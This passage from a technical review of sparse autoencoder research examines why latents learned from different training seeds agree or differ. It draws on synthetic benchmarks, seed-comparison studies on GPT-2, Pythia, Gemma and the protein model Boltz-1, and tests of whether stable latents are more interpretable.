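The theorem's conditions don't involve human meaning. Nelson and colleagues built one of their synthetic datasets from 4,096 random unit vectors with random active values, and different runs of one of their SAE variants learned almost identical dictionaries from it. These latents are very stable, but an explanation would have nothing to describe because the vectors are random.

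## Experiments on synthetic data with known structure

In a synthetic experiment, a researcher chooses a set of feature directions, decides which are active in each example and adds up the active ones. The SAE is trained only on these sums. Because the researcher knows the true directions, they can check how many the SAE found. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models allow this kind of check. The researcher can also change one property of the data while keeping the rest fixed.

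Synthetic data also allows recovery, the agreement between latents and the true directions, to be measured separately from stability. The usual measure of recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs latents with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosines. Good recovery guarantees stability, because two latents from different runs that are both within an angle $\theta$ of the same true direction are within $2\theta$ of each other. If both have a cosine of at least 0.93 with that direction, they are guaranteed to match at the 0.7 threshold. However, latents can be stable without recovering the true directions, because two runs can learn the same wrong ones.

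SAEs can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance in synthetic activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The features were independent, and the SAEs' settings matched the data.

### Many features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight directions, all with a coefficient of 1. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds. The latents for the 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in almost every run and aligned almost exactly with the true directions. The latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and were less well aligned.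 The same difference appeared with other subspace dimensions and other numbers of active directions. However, the unstable latents spanned subspaces that were more similar across runs than random subspaces would be.

Crowding has this effect because activations that contain two or more features from the plane put very little constraint on where the latents in the plane should point. Two latents on either side of the sum of those features can reproduce it exactly. If the eight active features are a uniform random sample, about half of the activations are of this kind.

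About a third of the activations contain exactly one feature from the plane. The SAE reconstructs these better if its latents match the true directions, because the other seven features use seven of the eight active latents and leave only one for the plane. But the benefit is small. If an SAE had 20 latents evenly spaced around the plane, 18 degrees apart, every true direction would be within 9 degrees of a latent, and using the nearest one would miss only 0.8% of the feature's squared length on average. If all features have length 1, this is about 0.1% of the squared length of the whole activation, whereas missing one of the 80 other features would lose about 12%. Rotating the ring of latents by several degrees would barely change the reconstruction error, so the starting weights can easily determine where the latents end up.

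Rotation within the plane can't explain the whole result. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent matches any direction within about 46 degrees. If every run had 20 latents spread around the plane, nearly all of them would have a match, even after a random rotation. So if the synthetic experiment used the same matching rule and threshold as the main one, many of the unstable latents must point partly out of the plane. This is plausible because a few latents already cover the plane well, which leaves the others free to learn any of the many combinations with features outside it. It would also explain why Gerasimov and colleagues describe the overlap between subspaces as clearly above a random baseline, a weaker result than finding the same plane every time.

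Gerasimov and colleagues also checked whether the reconstruction errors contained information about the true directions in the plane. Suppose an activation contains the feature (1, 0), in coordinates within the plane, but the SAE uses a latent along (0.98, 0.2) for it. If the SAE reconstructs everything else correctly, the error is (0.02, −0.2). Adding the latent's contribution back to the error gives (1, 0), the true feature. They computed this corrected vector for every activation with exactly one active unstable latent, clustered the vectors with $k$-means, and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres. The new directions were much closer to the true ones, but the recovery was still partial. One possible reason is that the sum of two features from the plane can lie near a single latent, and the corrected vector is then that sum rather than either feature.

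Gerasimov and colleagues call the features in the plane non-identifiable as individual latents. That describes the SAEs they trained, but the clustering result suggests that the data contained information about the individual directions and that minimising reconstruction error made little use of it. Explained variance did not improve when they froze the corrected directions and retrained the encoder. The check also requires knowing how many directions the plane contains, so they present it as a diagnostic, not a way to train SAEs.

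### Features with negative values

Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 true feature directions in 768 dimensions. In one dataset the directions are independent random vectors, and in the other they come from a mixture of Gaussians, so they form clusters and overlap more. For each activation, they drew a value for every feature from a normal distribution and kept only the 40 with the largest magnitude. They added no noise, and their SAEs match the data, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time.

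Nelson and colleagues then compared SAEs trained with different seeds. In the table, dictionary cosine is the average absolute cosine between paired latents. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The last column gives code overlap when the encoder is replaced by orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that chooses the active latents one at a time.

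| Directions | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary cosine | Code overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Independent | Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Independent | Signed, with aRIP penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Independent | Signed multistep, with aRIP penalty | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
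| Mixture | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| Mixture | Signed TopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Mixture | Signed, with aRIP penalty | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Mixture | Signed multistep, with aRIP penalty | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

The standard TopK SAE does badly on data that seems ideal for it. This is because half of the active features have negative values, and a TopK latent cannot be negative. The SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent a feature that takes both signs, so it would need 8,192 latents for this data, but it has 4,096.

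A rough calculation suggests that this shortage accounts for most of the instability. If each run learned a random half of the 8,192 signed directions, it could represent about half of the active features, leaving a squared error of around 0.5. Two runs would both have the right latent for an active feature a quarter of the time, so they would share at most about 10 of their 40 active latents, an overlap of 10/70, or 0.14. About 62% of the latents would have an exact partner in the other run, up to sign, and chance similarities among the rest would bring the average cosine to roughly 0.67. On the independent directions, the measured squared error is 0.447, the overlap is 0.113 and the average cosine is 0.606.

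The signed version keeps the 40 readings with the largest magnitude, positive or negative. This raises the dictionary cosine to 0.935, but the code overlap is only 0.487. Matching pursuit reaches an overlap of 0.914 with the same dictionaries, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from the encoder. The multistep version repeats the encoding five times. At each step, it uses a learned matrix to adjust the readings according to the previous code, which lets it correct for interference between active latents. With this encoder, two runs agree almost perfectly on both the dictionary and the codes.

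The aRIP penalty, which pushes directions that could be active together closer to perpendicular, contributes less. It makes no difference on the independent directions, which are already nearly perpendicular. On the mixture, it raises code overlap from 0.393 to 0.497. Yet the most stable SAE on the mixture has an aRIP score of 0.230, as poor as the signed SAE's score without the penalty (0.229). The true directions in this dataset are not all perpendicular, so the directions in a dictionary that recovers them cannot all be perpendicular either.

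Sparse structure in the data is therefore not enough for stability if the SAE cannot express that structure. However, the gap between TopK and the signed versions is weak evidence about TopK in general, because it depends on Nelson and colleagues' choice of signed values. Being able to represent negative values would not give the signed versions this advantage on data whose features are never negative.

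### Random layers can make data look sparser

The experiments so far start from data with sparse structure. Heap and colleagues also tested data without it, and studied how an untrained network changes both. Their sparse data has 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time and some correlation between features. Their unstructured data is Gaussian, with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both through a random two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers. The two sets of inputs and their outputs made four datasets.

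On the superposed inputs, SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the true directions almost perfectly when they had enough latents and the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. The random network's outputs have no known true directions, so recovery can't be measured on them. Heap and colleagues instead varied the penalty and recorded how sparse the codes were at each level of explained variance. They took sparser codes at the same explained variance as a sign of more superposition.

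By this measure, the superposed inputs were far sparser than the Gaussian ones. After the random network, the difference was small, and even the outputs from Gaussian inputs allowed fairly sparse codes. The pattern was similar for GloVe word vectors from 2014, though the gap between them and matched Gaussian data was smaller than for the synthetic features. Passing either the word vectors or the Gaussian data through a random network again allowed sparser codes.

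One explanation is that random layers create something like superposition. Another is that they stretch some directions more than others. An SAE can explain more variance with fewer latents when the variance is concentrated in a few directions, even if the data is Gaussian and has no distinct features. Comparing the outputs with Gaussian data of the same covariance would help distinguish these explanations. Heap and colleagues trained with ten seeds on the synthetic data and measured sparsity and reconstruction, but they did not compare the dictionaries, so the experiment does not show whether the latents are stable across seeds.

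### Features that occur together

Features in text are rarely independent. Researchers have used small synthetic models to study how SAEs handle hierarchies, in which a child feature (such as "dog") is active only when its parent ("animal") is.

*Broken Latents* describes an L1 SAE with four latents trained on four perpendicular features, one of which is the child of another. The SAE learned the two unrelated features correctly. Its latent for the parent fired only when the child was absent, and its latent for the child had a decoder direction that combined parent and child. This is absorption, and the L1 penalty rewards each step towards it. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and let both features have a value of 1. When both are active, the parent latent takes the value $1-\delta$ and the child latent supplies the missing part of the parent. With decoder directions of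 unit length, the penalty is proportional to

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2} ,$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is exact at every value of $\delta$, so nothing in the loss opposes absorption. Because the incentive is the same in every run, absorption can produce latents that are stable but do not match the true features.

Surplus latents can have a different effect. In another experiment, *Broken Latents* gave an SAE eight latents for four independent features that were equally strong and equally frequent. Ideally, four latents would learn the features and the other four would die, but the SAE learned a duplicate and a latent for one pair of features occurring together. There are six such pairs, and nothing in the data favours any of them, so the choice of pair must depend on chance, and another seed could easily combine a different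 pair. In a tied SAE, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, four latents learned the true features and the other four died.

SAEs with too few latents merge features for a different reason. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more frequent one correctly. When the less frequent feature fired only if the other did, as in a hierarchy, the latent learned a mixture of the two. When the features tended not to fire together, it learned the more frequent feature minus some of the other. A strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing only when the features were positively correlated but not hierarchical. An SAE with two latents learned both correlated features correctly.

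The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose the parent $f_1$ occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with the child $f_2$ in 10%, and the rest are zero. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ misses the child whenever it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards $f_2$ adds a small error when the parent occurs alone but captures part of the child, and the average error falls to 0.07. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. Their loss curves for this case have a single minimum, so training should reach the same mixture from every seed.

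Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption by training nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. But the smallest groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these complications in a larger test, with activations generated from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. Some features also correlate across hierarchies, and the most common feature is hundreds of times more frequent than the rarest. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are features.

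No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs were best at detecting when a feature was active, with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. Logistic regression, trained with the correct answers for the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect at least those features. Stronger correlations between features raised the SAEs' explained variance but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as one would expect if SAEs merge correlated features.

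Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds for each setting, and the scores hardly varied between them. This doesn't show that the latents were stable, since two dictionaries can recover different features and still have the same average score.

The benchmark also complicates Nelson and colleagues' result that a more powerful encoder makes SAEs more stable. Of the SAEs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, those that choose their active latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. With fewer dimensions and more overlap between features, their explained variance rose while their recovery got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the encoder exploits chance overlaps between features. The number of latents may explain why the two studies differ. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs have a latent for every feature, so the best reconstruction uses the true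 directions. The benchmark's SAEs have one latent for every four features, so they have to approximate the missing features with other latents, which a more powerful encoder does better.

### From synthetic to real activations

All of these results depend on assumptions about the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate and overlap, so nobody knows what values to use in a synthetic model. Real networks may also have kinds of structure that no one has thought to include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the failures on their benchmark come from the SAEs and their training, not from the hypothesis that features are directions. That follows for the benchmark, where every feature is a fixed direction by construction, but failures on a language model could also arise because the hypothesis is wrong.

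Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that their benchmark reproduces several known behaviours of SAEs on language models, such as poor detection of individual concepts. This makes the benchmark more credible, but different structures can produce the same behaviour. For example, instability can come from features crowded into a plane, from negative values that the SAE cannot represent, or from surplus latents, so finding unstable latents in a language model does not by itself show which of these is responsible. Gerasimov and colleagues present crowding as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

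A stronger test is to check a prediction from the synthetic model on a real one. If hedging occurs in language models, giving an SAE more latents should change the existing ones, because they no longer have to compensate for the features that the new latents represent. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and continued training. The existing decoder directions shifted along the new ones by more than expected by chance at every width up to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger in narrow SAEs.

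Remedies that work on synthetic data have transferred less well to language models. Tied SAEs with enough latents avoided absorption in small synthetic models, but *Broken Latents* reports that they still showed similar problems on Gemma 2 2B. The signed multistep SAE of Nelson and colleagues was almost perfectly stable on independent synthetic features. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructed the activations better than standard TopK, but its dictionaries were slightly less consistent. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation. One might also expect this result if Pythia-160M has more features than the SAE has latents.

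## Repeated training on the activations of trained networks

On the activations of a trained network, researchers can measure how stable latents are but not whether they recover the true features.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the feedforward part of the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. This part processes each token separately and adds its output to the residual stream, the vector that runs through all the layers. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

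They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two other SAEs, with 131,000 latents each and trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared 30%.

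The cosines formed two groups. Some latents had a close counterpart in the other run, while the rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were matched to latents that pointed in quite different directions. Adding more runs produced counterparts for few of the orphans. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none, a difference that a single percentage for a pair of runs does not show.

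Agreement between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. They think runs disagree because the loss has many local minima and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, since longer training makes absorption worse but increased agreement between their runs.

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8 and compared runs by the mean correlation coefficient, here the average cosine of matched pairs from two learned dictionaries. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.80. They take this as evidence that SAEs can be highly consistent if researchers choose the architecture and settings well.

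A mean cosine of 0.80 does not imply that two runs share 80% of their latents. Song and colleagues also count the pairs in each range of similarity, and 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) have a cosine above 0.58. None of their ranges ends at 0.7, but if the mean for those two runs is 0.80, the counts imply that between 48% and 83% of pairs are above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's 42% also requires the encoders to agree, so the two results may be closer than they look.

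The choice of metric can't explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall mean must be below 0.72. Song and colleagues' SAEs were therefore more stable by their own measure too, with TopK reaching 0.80. Their SAEs had half as many latents, which should improve stability according to Paulo and Belrose's results. Song and colleagues also searched for the settings that gave each type of SAE the highest consistency across three runs, and reported the consistency of those settings. The 0.80 is therefore close to the best that TopK could do in their set-up, and a researcher who tunes for reconstruction shouldn't expect the same result. However, they trained on only 500 million tokens, which should have made their SAEs less stable. The two studies also took activations from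 different places in the network, and nobody has isolated the effect of that difference.

More latents do not necessarily hurt. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features. The latents matched the true directions well, with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed at only 0.77, because several latents fitted each feature about equally well and the runs differed in which ones they learned. SAEs with 80 latents for 800 features did worse, scoring 0.74 for matching the true directions and 0.62 for agreement between runs. Even these scores overstate how well the SAEs did, because the activations had only 20 dimensions, where random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.5.

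In a variation on this experiment, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into 100 clusters and let only features from the same cluster occur together. This raised the agreement between runs slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67, but the match with the true directions did not change.

Before 2025, researchers had reason to think that SAEs were stable. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier reports that different seeds shared more than 90% of latents on GPT-2. One study they cite, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024), found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar latents from two seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier SAEs were more stable because they had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. The number of latents is a poor explanation for Braun and colleagues' result, since their SAEs started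 with 46,080 latents and kept about 26,000 alive, close to the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. ReLU is a better explanation, since Paulo and Belrose's own ReLU runs on GPT-2 agreed with each other more than their TopK runs did.

Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of reconstructing its activations. These SAEs learned quite different latents when trained from different seeds. When they added a term to reconstruct later layers' activations, the latents became similar across seeds again. The network and layer were the same throughout, so the training objective can by itself determine whether latents recur across seeds.

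Song and colleagues find the opposite order, ranking TopK and BatchTopK above ReLU. Their breakdown by activation frequency suggests that rarely active latents lowered the ReLU SAE's mean score. Many of its latents almost never fired, these latents had poor matches in the other run, and the mean counts every latent equally. A group that kept more of its ReLU latents in use could easily get the opposite ranking.

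### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so any two runs would share about three quarters of their latents. This count is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions.

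In a table that compares types of SAE, about 52% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable by the cut-offs of 95% and 5%. Another table, which compares layers and models, gives 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same setting, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the difference. They describe the middle of the distribution as sparsely populated, but by the first pair of figures, 38% of latents lie between the cut-offs, many of them just below the upper one.

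Longer training removes only some of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training therefore seems to make latents more stable if they already reappear fairly often across runs, and to do little for those that rarely do.

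The type of SAE matters much more. The table shows some of their results for the same layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
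| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. ReLU SAEs are the most stable and explain the least variance, and raising $k$ in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but makes more latents unstable. The trade-off is not strict. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explains as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, but has less than a third as many unstable latents. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE with 32, but has a ninth as many unstable latents, although the TopK results suggest that having nearly three times as many active latents should make it less stable.

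All these SAEs were trained on the same activations, but their share of unstable latents ranges from 0.3% to 11.8%. The stability of a single type of SAE therefore does not reveal the structure of a layer.

### Layers, models and widths

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on three models at several layers and widths. Each cell gives the unstable share followed by the stable share, in percent.

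| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 / 33.9 | 16.1 / 35.6 | 8.8 / 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 / 44.7 | 6.6 / 44.0 | 5.1 / 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 / 48.4 | 3.5 / 47.0 | 4.0 / 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6 / 42.1 | 10.9 / 55.8 | 4.9 / 63.4 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2 / 51.3 | 9.6 / 56.9 | 46.8 / 31.6 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4 / 46.1 | 7.7 / 52.7 | 11.4 / 45.6 |
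| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2 / 65.3 | 2.7 / 64.7 | 2.1 / 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 / 56.3 | 1.2 / 54.8 | 2.4 / 48.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5 / 68.1 | 0.8 / 62.9 | 2.0 / 50.9 |

Every setting has both stable and unstable latents. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the share of unstable latents mostly falls with depth. Paulo and Belrose similarly found lower agreement between runs at the start of the network than in the middle layers, but agreement was also lower in the last layer.

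Width has no consistent effect on the unstable share. Quadrupling the number of latents cuts it by more than half at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M but raises it at layer 10. The drop at layer 4 may occur because early layers still contain a lot of detail about individual tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents has to group the rare ones, and different runs may group them differently. A wider SAE would have less need to group them. The stable share falls with width in all but one of the GPT-2 and Gemma settings, which is closer to what Paulo and Belrose's results would predict.

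The 46.8% for Pythia-160M at layer 7 is much higher than the 9.6% for the same layer with half as many latents, and than the 4.9% and 11.4% for layers 4 and 10 at the full width. The activations of layer 7 are very unlikely to be the only cause, because narrower SAEs do well on them. A failure in training seems more likely. For example, latents that die early would stay close to their random initial directions and so would not match latents in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues mention that some Pythia settings deviate from the trend with depth but do not explain why.

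The GPT-2 rows don't establish that later layers have more stable latents because their activations are better structured. Layers also differ in the size of their activations, in how unevenly the variance is spread over directions and in how well $k = 64$ suits them. Models differ in even more ways. For example, the narrowest SAE has 21 times as many latents as GPT-2 has dimensions, but only seven times as many as Gemma 2 2B has. None of these comparisons separately measures how structured the activations are, and none changes the structure while holding the rest fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to doing so with a control that randomised GPT-2's weights but kept the architecture and the SAE settings.

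### What separates stable from unstable latents

Unstable latents tend to fire less often. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the average unstable latent was active on 0.18% of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44%. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. The mean cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for those that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens, 0.84 in the middle of the range, and 0.96 for the few that fired on more than 2.7% of tokens. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents seldom reappear in other runs. But frequency doesn't fully predict stability, since they found a good number of orphans that fired more often than latents shared by all nine runs.

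Song and colleagues offer an explanation from synthetic data. They grouped features into clusters with very unequal frequencies and counted how many latents a TopK SAE devoted to each. The number grew roughly as the 1.4th power of the cluster's frequency, so a cluster twice as frequent got about 2.6 times as many latents. Rare clusters ended up with far fewer latents than features. An SAE can't represent all the features of such a cluster, so which ones it learns or how it merges them depends on chance.

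Unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen latents and measured how much explained variance the SAE lost. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for stable latents firing about 2.4 times as often. Removing the unstable latents still reduced explained variance much less. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much less when they put the damaged reconstruction back into the model.

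Latents could easily be unstable because they are unimportant, rather than the other way around. If a latent accounts for a large part of the reconstruction, a small error in its direction raises the loss a lot, so training will correct that error whatever the starting weights. A latent that contributes little can point in many directions with almost the same loss.

Gerasimov and colleagues' main claim is that unstable latents differ from run to run within a region that stays the same. They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies. For a matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, let $p_k$ be the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. The effective rank is

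$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right),$$

which equals the number of dimensions if the directions are spread evenly over all of them and is lower if they concentrate in some. Comparing groups of equal size, they found an effective rank of 0.80 to 0.81 times the full 768 dimensions for stable latents and 0.59 to 0.65 times for unstable ones. The effective rank depends on the size of the group. A group of 768 random directions would score about 0.80, so the stable latents may be spread about as widely as random directions, with only the unstable ones concentrated.

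They then tested whether unstable latents concentrate in the same part of the space in every run. The leading dimensions of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as their own. This alone is modest evidence, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space already captures 65% of the squared length of an average direction. The result of a second test is less likely to arise by chance. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run did nearly as well on another run, with an F1 score of about 0.7 in both cases, so unstable latents lie in a recognisable part of the space.

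It is unclear whether lying in this subspace makes the latents unstable. In the synthetic example, 20 features shared a plane that a handful of latents could cover. In GPT-2, the roughly 1,600 unstable latents have an effective rank of 450 to 500 dimensions, which leaves far more room for distinct directions. Similar crowding would have to occur in many smaller subspaces that the overall rank does not reveal. Rarity, weak effect on the loss and concentration in a subspace are also correlated in the data, so any one of them could account for part of what the others seem to explain.

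### Whether stable latents are easier to interpret

Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain every latent in two SAEs and scored the explanations by detection, with an average score of 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to score higher, but many orphans also had good explanations. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed this latent, and anyone who trained only the first could not have told from the latent itself that it depended on the seed.

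A high cosine between the decoder directions of two latents from different runs is a reasonable sign that they represent the same concept. Song and colleagues had one language model explain both latents in each pair and another rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. In samples of 20 pairs per range, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

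In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, those of unstable latents contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (38.9% against 11.3%) and the word "phrase" less often (4.1% against 32.0%). Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". GPT-5, given a hundred labelled explanations and no other information, sorted a hundred new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

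By Gerasimov and colleagues' description, twelve of the fourteen contexts in each test came from places where the latent was active, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would get 0.86, above the threshold of 0.7. Their finding about perfect scores doesn't have this weakness, because a perfect score also requires getting the two random contexts right. But that finding may reflect how rarely the latents fire rather than their stability, since unstable latents fire less often and an explainer may do worse on rare latents.

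A fair test would compare stable and unstable latents that fire equally often. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, using Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents from three seeds and defined a latent's stability as its average absolute cosine similarity with its partners in the other two runs. To test interpretability, they showed a language model five stretches of protein with the relevant amino acids marked, four where a latent fires and one where a different latent does, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A latent passed if the model was right at least 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test needs no written explanation of the latent, so it measures whether the latent's examples have something visible in common.

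Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most and least stable latents, matched on activation frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. They attribute this to the matching, which left both groups with high-frequency latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. A separate analysis across 21 layers supports this explanation. They checked how well each latent detected known annotations, such as helices or binding sites. Selecting latents with a stability of at least 0.5 raised the share that passed by a factor of 1.47 overall, but made no difference among the fifth that fired most often. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a link between stability and interpretability.

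Jedryszek and Crook next sampled rarer latents and tested 141 of them. Nine of the 17 with a stability of at least 0.5 passed (53%), compared with eight of the other 124 (6.5%). The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, although they chose this band of frequencies after seeing the null result and knowing that stability had predicted annotations there.

It is less clear what the test measured. A simple rule that used only the identities of the marked amino acids picked the odd one out slightly more often than the language model did, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with the model also passed with the rule. The share of a latent's activations that fall on its most frequent amino acid predicted success better than stability did, and measuring it requires only one SAE. Once Jedryszek and Crook accounted for this share, stability no longer improved the prediction significantly ($p = 0.06$).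 Much of the link between stability and interpretability here may come from latents that detect a single amino acid, which are easy both to recognise and to learn in every run.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents were those for surface details such as letter patterns, but in the protein model, latents for amino-acid identity, the most superficial property of a protein, were the most stable. Among the best latents for each annotated concept, 56% of those for amino acids recurred in both other runs, compared with 16% for local structure and 15% for biological function. The difference makes sense if stability depends on how common and distinct a feature is, and little on how superficial it is. There are only 20 standard amino acids and each occurs constantly, whereas English has thousands of rare word fragments with no obvious way to group them.

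A stability filter would discard some of the most interesting latents in Boltz-1. Four of these fired on amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place, and one fired on a histidine in a short motif typical of kinases, a large family of enzymes. Their stabilities were between 0.21 and 0.41. The histidine latent fired on nine of the 23 examples of the motif in the data, 114 times the rate expected among histidines in general. It seems unlikely to be an accident of the seed, even though other seeds did not reproduce it.

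Jedryszek and Crook also looked for shared subspaces behind these five latents. For each, they took up to eight latents that tend to fire with it and compared the space they span across runs. The overlap was 0.13, against 0.36 for latents that detect amino acids, and no higher than for latents that had failed the test. This result doesn't support Gerasimov and colleagues' account, in which runs divide up the same region differently. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison covers only five latents, and groups of eight are much smaller than the whole set of unstable latents. These SAEs are also hardly sparse, with 256 latents active at a time in a space of 384 dimensions, and high values of $k$ made latents less stable in both studies that varied it.

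### Sets of active latents

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, it could still give an unreliable picture of individual inputs, because researchers interpret an input by looking at the set of latents that fire on it. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied how these sets change within a single SAE. They put a noun into a fixed sentence such as "This is a shovel", recorded which latents fired on the noun, and then added up to five adjectives. If latents represented separate properties, a yellow shovel should keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this on toy data built from known directions.

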